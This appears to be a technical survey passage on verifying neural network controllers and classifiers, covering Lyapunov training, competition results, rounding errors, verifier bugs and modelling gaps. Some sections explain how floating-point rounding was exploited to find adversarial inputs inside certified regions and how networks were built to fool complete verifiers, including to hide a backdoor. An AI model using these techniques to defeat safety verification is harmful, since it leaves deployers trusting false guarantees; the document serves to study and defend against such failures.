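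In the 2026 verification competition, only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the Lyapunov problems, although not every tool tried. ACT, for instance, entered cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates, but no Lyapunov benchmark. Lyapunov problems were also awkward to state before 2026 because, according to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's original specification language could not describe a property that uses the same network more than once. The Lyapunov condition uses V twice, so a benchmark had to merge V, the controller and the plant into a single network. The language's second version, released in 2026, removes this limit.

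### Training on counterexamples

A controller trained only for performance may have no Lyapunov function that anyone can find, so researchers usually train the controller and V together. The most common method is counterexample-guided training:

1. Search the box for states that violate the Lyapunov condition.
2. Add them to the training data.
3. Adjust the controller and V to reduce the violations at all the states collected so far.
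4. Repeat until the search finds no more violations, then run a verifier.

Dai and colleagues used the integer-programming solver for the search, which made every round slow. Yang and colleagues used projected gradient descent, the same attack as for image classifiers, and ran the verifier only after training had finished. They added a loss term that pulls chosen states into the certified region, and a penalty on large weights that makes the networks easier to bound. They started training with a small box and gradually enlarged it.

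The choice of condition mattered as much as the search. For both planar quadrotors, the attack kept finding violations when training required a decrease over the whole box. With the weaker condition, the attack quickly stopped finding violations during training of the lidar version.

As with adversarial training of classifiers, failing to find a counterexample does not prove that none exists. The final network may satisfy the condition everywhere and still be too hard to verify. Li and colleagues also say that the method usually needs specially designed starting weights.

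### Training on the verifier's bound

The alternative is to train on the verifier's bounds, as in certified training of classifiers. Shi, Li, Hsieh and Zhang introduced such a method, CT-BaB, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024). A Lyapunov condition has to hold over a whole operating region, which is much larger than the perturbation set around an image, so a single bound over the region would be far too loose. CT-BaB therefore divides the region into boxes and computes a lower bound on the condition's margin in each. The loss is the average shortfall below zero. For example, four boxes with lower bounds of −0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.3 give a loss of (0.2 + 0.1)/4 = 0.075.

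When training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, the method splits the box and continues with the two halves. It can also search for counterexamples within each box and add them to the loss. If the loss from the bounds reaches zero, every box satisfies the condition, so training has produced the proof. Training on counterexamples alone can reach zero loss while violations remain between the sampled states.

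Li and colleagues report that a planar quadrotor controller trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. This gain is useful, but the result covers only one system.

Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025), in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, train on reachable sets instead of a Lyapunov function. At every training step, they compute a box of possible states for each time step with CROWN. The loss grows with the boxes' distance from the goal, their overlap with obstacles, and their volume, and it includes no separate reward for good driving.

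They tested the method on a simple vehicle driving around two obstacles to a goal. An earlier method, which estimates gradients numerically, produced a controller that was very sensitive to the starting state. A linear controller trained with CROWN's bounds avoided the obstacles in simulations, but the boxes computed for it overlapped one obstacle. A network with three hidden layers reached the goal in 24 steps, with all its boxes clear of the obstacles. The method also worked for a quadrotor model with six state variables over 20 steps.

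In another experiment, training made a controller easier to verify without noticeably changing its behaviour. Chaudhury and colleagues trained two controllers with losses that differed only in how heavily they penalised the volume of the boxes. The two drove almost identically in simulations, but the boxes were much smaller with the heavier penalty.

Reachable sets can also support a guarantee for unlimited time. With an extra penalty on changes between late boxes, the box at step 23 lay entirely inside the box at step 22. Every state in the earlier box therefore leads back into it, so the vehicle can never leave. A barrier function gives the same kind of guarantee. But this box measured 5.5 by 1.0 units and the goal was a square with sides of 1, so the proof keeps the vehicle near the goal but not necessarily inside it.

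### Two controllers for the same robot

The robot navigation task in the closed-loop competition directly tests training for verifiability. It has two controllers of identical design, each with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the other was trained by passing whole sets of states through the network and updating the weights from the resulting sets of actions.

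| Tool | Ordinary training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 411.6 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 134.9 s with 640 cells | 22.5 s with 25 cells |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 s |
| immrax | no result reported | 32.6 s with 225 cells |

CORA was 181 times faster on the second controller, mainly because it had to split repeatedly to verify the first. CROWN-Reach needed 26 times fewer cells on the second but was only six times faster. JuliaReach could verify only the second. These three tools use quite different methods, and the second controller was easier to verify with all of them, so the benefit of the training was not limited to one verifier's relaxation.

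Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this kind of training and test it on a version of the same task. They place a small box around each state and compute a zonotope that contains every action the controller might take in it. In the simpler version of their method, training then maximises

Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·(sum of ln wᵢ).

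Here Q is the predicted total reward, s is the state, c is the centre of the zonotope, and wᵢ is the zonotope's width in the i-th action. The radius of the box is ε, and η sets the weight given to narrow zonotopes. Both ε and η were 0.1 in the experiments, so halving the width of one action counted as much as an extra 0.69 in predicted reward. A narrower range of actions slows the growth of the reachable set at every step. The competition task has 30 control steps, and a set that grows 5% less at each step ends up about a fifth as wide.

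To measure the benefit, Wendl and colleagues used CORA to compute a guaranteed minimum total reward when every observation can be slightly wrong. Their controllers could be verified with observation errors up to nine times as large as other training methods allowed. Controllers trained against attacks did better than ordinary ones under the same attacks, but their guaranteed minimum was no higher. Loose bounds can also produce a low guarantee, so this result does not prove that the attack-trained controllers are fragile.

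Both navigation controllers complete the task, but Sasaki and colleagues report no other measure of performance, so the competition results do not show what performance the second one lost. In other tests, Wendl and colleagues found that a drone moving only up and down flew more slowly and reached its goal later after set-based training. More generally, controllers trained this way can do worse than ordinary ones when the observations are accurate or nearly so. On the navigation task, the simpler version of set-based training took almost twice as long as ordinary training, and a version that also passes sets through the network that predicts rewards took about five times as long.

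## From 2020: rounding errors, faulty verifiers and simplified models

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical model in which the network computes with real numbers and the plant follows its equations exactly. In practice, computers round numbers, verifiers contain bugs, and equations of motion omit some effects. So a certificate can be false for the real system even if the theorem behind it is correct.

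### Rounding errors

Computers round the result of almost every operation. In single precision, a 32-bit format that many neural networks use, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 10⁸ therefore changes nothing, and

(10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 0, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 = 1.

In 64-bit double precision, both orders give 1. Software libraries add numbers in different orders to run faster, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different machines.

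Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used such differences to attack networks that a verifier had certified. The verifier was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues. The attack has three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify can only just prove it robust. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
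2. Use MIPVerify to find the image in the perturbation set where the correct class has almost its smallest lead. By construction, this lead is close to zero.
3. Change the pixels of that image by random amounts of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ and keep the changes that reduce the lead, until rounding errors make it negative.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 digits and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing a convolution in the software library PyTorch. In 82 of the 320 cases they found an adversarial example that the certificate had ruled out. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

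These images were darkened so that MIPVerify could only just prove them robust. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. Such inputs are unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker can search for them.

A loose relaxation gives some protection against attacks that exploit rounding errors. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds are too loose to prove a property that only just holds. This protection disappears if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network with a neuron whose largest possible input is exactly zero, so in exact arithmetic its output is always zero. The rival class has a constant score of 10⁻⁷. CROWN correctly proved that the neuron never activates, but in all five implementations rounding errors raised the neuron's output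 above 10⁻⁷ and changed the predicted class. Multiplying the scores by 10⁷ at the end makes them look normal. Anyone who trusts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate is therefore at risk.

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues also designed networks whose actual robustness differs from what a complete verifier computes. They exploited rounding in the verifier's solver and could use it to hide a backdoor, an input pattern that triggers wrong answers.

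### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is to leave a margin, such as proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for ε = 0.09999. Jia and Rinard warn that this doesn't guarantee robustness, because nobody has bounded the rounding error and a network's designer can make that error as large as they like.

With outward rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so its intervals contain the exact result. DeepZ and DeepPoly do this, and Ladner and colleagues list PyRAT as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. The extra operations take time. The analysis also has to match how the deployed network computes, because using Winograd convolution or a lower-precision chip can invalidate the guarantee.

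Another option is to restrict the network's activations and weights to coarse steps. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is also greater than twice an upper bound on the rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple restores the exact value. The verifier's results then match the network's exactly, but Jia and Rinard note that researchers know less about training and verifying such networks for robustness.

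*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows why outward rounding alone is not enough. It distinguishes theoretical soundness, which means bounding the output of the exact network, from practical soundness, which means bounding what the deployed network computes. In the example above, a verifier working in double precision correctly finds that (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 1, while a deployed network working in single precision gets 0. A designer can make the network behave well when this value is 1 and badly when it is 0. In the paper's experiments, every verifier tested gave wrong results on networks built to detect the order and precision of operations. A practically sound verifier would have to cover every order and precision that the deployed system might use, which the paper argues is much harder to compute.

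In a feedback loop, rounding adds an error at every step. For an ordinary controller, this error is much smaller than the slack in the relaxations, and a verifier can include it as a small disturbance. Rounding matters most where a proof has almost no margin, as in Lyapunov proofs close to the target.

### Testing verifiers

A bug in a verifier can produce a false proof, and nobody will notice unless someone finds a counterexample. The competition's vision transformer benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, its designers warn, because they removed the images for which an attack succeeded. ACT reported 200 proofs on this benchmark, which did not really test whether they were correct.

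*SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers with counterexamples known only to the benchmark's designers. The designers train a network to give wrong answers at chosen points and correct, robust answers almost everywhere else. Ordinary attacks tend to miss the chosen points, so the verifier has to attempt a proof, and any proof it reports is false. The original set has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every task in that year's version had a counterexample. In the 2026 version, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 properties, so a verifier can no longer safely answer "violated" every time.

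Another benchmark has known answers because its networks encode 3-SAT problems, 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable. The encoding is much like the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete.

Ladner and colleagues count these penalised results in the main track of 2026:

| Tool | Penalised results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
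| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT problems |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT problems |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The count includes both false proofs and reported violations without a valid counterexample. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples, so most of its 955 counted results are probably not false proofs.

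NeuralSAT's case is less clear. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 tasks on the sentence classifiers, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. NeuralSAT proved 390 of the 418 properties that hold, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties were for those properties. At least 58 were for violated properties, where NeuralSAT either reported a false proof or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on the benchmark its own team had proposed.

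Developers can also look for bugs in a verifier using problems whose answers they don't know. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether every intermediate value lies within the bounds ACT has computed. A value outside its bounds reveals a bug, but finding none does not prove the verifier correct.

A verifier can also prove the wrong property. The competition's first specification language had no precisely defined syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read it, and the tools accepted slightly different versions. The 2026 language has a formal grammar and shared software for reading it.

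### Checking a counterexample

The organisers check a counterexample by running the network on it. In earlier years they allowed small violations of the specification's limits, because tools and reference software round differently. But allowing inputs slightly outside their limits changes the problem. Suppose that x must lie between 0 and 1 and the property is 1.00005 − x > 0. The property holds for every allowed x, but x = 1.0001, just outside the range, violates it. If the organisers accept that input, one tool can correctly report a proof while another correctly reports a violation.

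Since 2026 the input has to satisfy its limits exactly. The organisers run the network with fixed software versions on a CPU, and there are three possible outcomes:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof receives a penalty.
- If the output comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers do not penalise tools that reported a proof.
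- Otherwise they reject the counterexample.

Borderline cases remain because the reference run also rounds. If the correct class leads by 10⁻⁸ in exact arithmetic, the run may show it behind by 10⁻⁸, and the organisers would penalise a correct proof. Fixing the software makes this verdict reproducible, but other software could give a different one. For someone who deploys the network on the same software and hardware, the reference run is the more relevant result.

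### Proofs that another program can check

A reported proof has no such simple test. One solution is for the verifier to write its proof down so that a small, separate program can check it. For linear constraints, the proof can be a list of multipliers. Take the two-neuron example used earlier to explain the convex relaxation barrier, and suppose the property is h₁ + h₂ < 3.1. A counterexample would need h₁ + h₂ ≥ 3.1. Adding the upper edges of the two triangles gives

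h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3,

which is a contradiction. The multipliers here are all 1, and the checker only has to multiply and add. By a theorem called Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution.

The verifier can search for multipliers with fast, rounded arithmetic, because any non-negative multipliers give a valid inequality. The checker repeats the sum with exact fractions. If some terms do not cancel completely, it bounds the remainder using the known ranges of the variables, which weakens the result only slightly. A proof by branch and bound needs a list of multipliers for every case, and the checker must confirm that the cases cover everything. The limits l and u need proofs too, because the triangles depend on them.

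Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proofs of this kind to Marabou in 2022 and tested them on the ACAS Xu networks. The program that checks the proofs could itself contain bugs, so Desmartin and colleagues later rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it correct. NeuralSAT's developers also published a method for generating and checking proofs.

The competition does not yet require any of this. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, so accepting α,β-CROWN's 1,982 proofs in 2026 still means trusting the program. Even a formally checked proof applies only to the network in exact arithmetic, unless its inequalities also allow for rounding in the deployed network.

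### Controllers that act at intervals

A proof about a feedback loop also depends on how the model describes time. A digital controller holds each action until its next reading, but immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report a task where this assumption changes the result. A pendulum starts between 1 and 1.175 radians from upright, and between 0.5 and 1 second later its angle must stay between 0 and 1. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this property for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control the system is different and the property fails, because in a simulation from the largest starting angle and speed, the angle was outside the permitted range at 0.5 seconds.

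A controller can also be stable in a simplified model but unstable in practice. Suppose x changes at the rate u, and the controller sets u = −kx. Under continuous control, x is multiplied by e^(−k) every second. If the controller reads x and updates u only once per second, x is multiplied by 1 − k instead. With k = 1, continuous control leaves 37% of the starting value after one second, while the sampled controller reaches zero. With k = 3, continuous control leaves 5%, but the sampled controller overshoots to −2 times the starting value, and its distance from zero keeps doubling every second. A stability proof that assumes continuous control would therefore not hold for this digital controller.

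A continuous-time proof covers the digital controller only if it allows for outdated readings. If the controller acts every h seconds, the state has moved by at most h times its highest speed since the last reading. The verifier can treat this distance as an observation error. Any time spent computing the action adds to h.

Other tasks had the same result in both versions, among them cruise control and the navigation controller from set-based training.

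### Time steps instead of continuous motion

Some verifiers also replace the plant's continuous motion with Euler's formula, which applies the rate of change at the start of a step to the whole step:

x(t + Δ) ≈ x(t) + Δ·f(x(t), u).

Akinwande and colleagues define the system that CLIPPER verifies by an update of this form, so CLIPPER's proofs apply to the discrete system, not the continuous plant. The two can diverge. For example, if the plant's state circles the origin at one radian per second, its distance from the origin stays constant. Euler's formula moves the state along a tangent, so with Δ = 0.1 the distance grows by 0.5% per step, or 37% over a full turn.

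Extending a proof to the continuous plant requires a bound on the error of each step. If the rate of change itself changes no faster than M, this error is at most MΔ²/2. CLIPPER's model already includes a bounded disturbance at every step, so a user could make that bound large enough to include the error. The proof would then cover the real state at the end of each step.

It would still leave out the motion between time steps. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 2 metres in a 0.2-second step, and could clip the corner of an obstacle between two safe positions. Tools that use Taylor models, such as CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, account for this motion by enclosing the plant's states over the whole interval.

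Simulated violations can be wrong for the same reason. When CORA finds a simulated run that breaks a requirement, it computes a reachable set around that run to confirm the violation.

### Approximate plants

The equations are approximations too. Sasaki and colleagues describe the equations for the spacecraft's relative motion as a first-order approximation, the airplane model has no separate aerodynamics, and the pendulum model has no friction. The proofs for the aircraft-avoidance task cover only a pilot who picks the acceleration by a fixed rule.

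A small modelling error can matter. The simulated quadrotor has a mass of 1.4 kilograms and must hold its altitude to within 6 centimetres. If the real quadrotor were 5% heavier and its thrust stayed just enough to balance the model's weight, it would drop 6 centimetres in about half a second. The controller would correct some of this drop, but the proof does not cover the heavier quadrotor.

A proof covers the real plant only if it includes a disturbance at least as large as the difference between the equations and the plant's actual motion. The unicycle task includes an error of up to 0.0001 in the acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, so its proof does not cover an error that varies during the run.

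The Lyapunov benchmark in the 2026 competition replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them. A verifier could bound the difference between this network and the equations, because both are formulas. Engineers have to measure the difference between the equations and a real aircraft, and their measurements cover only the conditions they have tried. If both errors have known bounds, the Lyapunov proof can allow for them as it does for wind.

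### Cameras replaced by image generators

No simple equation gives the image a camera takes in a particular state, so verifiers replace the camera with a learned image generator. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark in which an aircraft steers along a taxiway by camera. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and passes an image to the controller. Together, the generator and controller form a network with only four inputs, and nine tools solved all 60 tasks.

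These results cover every picture the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but a real camera can take others. To include them, one would have to show that every real picture differs by at most some η per pixel from a picture the generator can produce for the same state. The verifier would then have to allow for pixel changes of up to η as well.

Testing this condition on photographs cannot prove that it always holds. If 3,000 randomly chosen photographs all meet it, one can be 95% confident that no more than one photograph in 1,000 taken in similar circumstances fails. For a camera that takes ten photographs per second, this still allows one failure every 100 seconds on average. If none of the photographs show the taxiway in fog, the test provides no evidence about whether the condition holds in fog.
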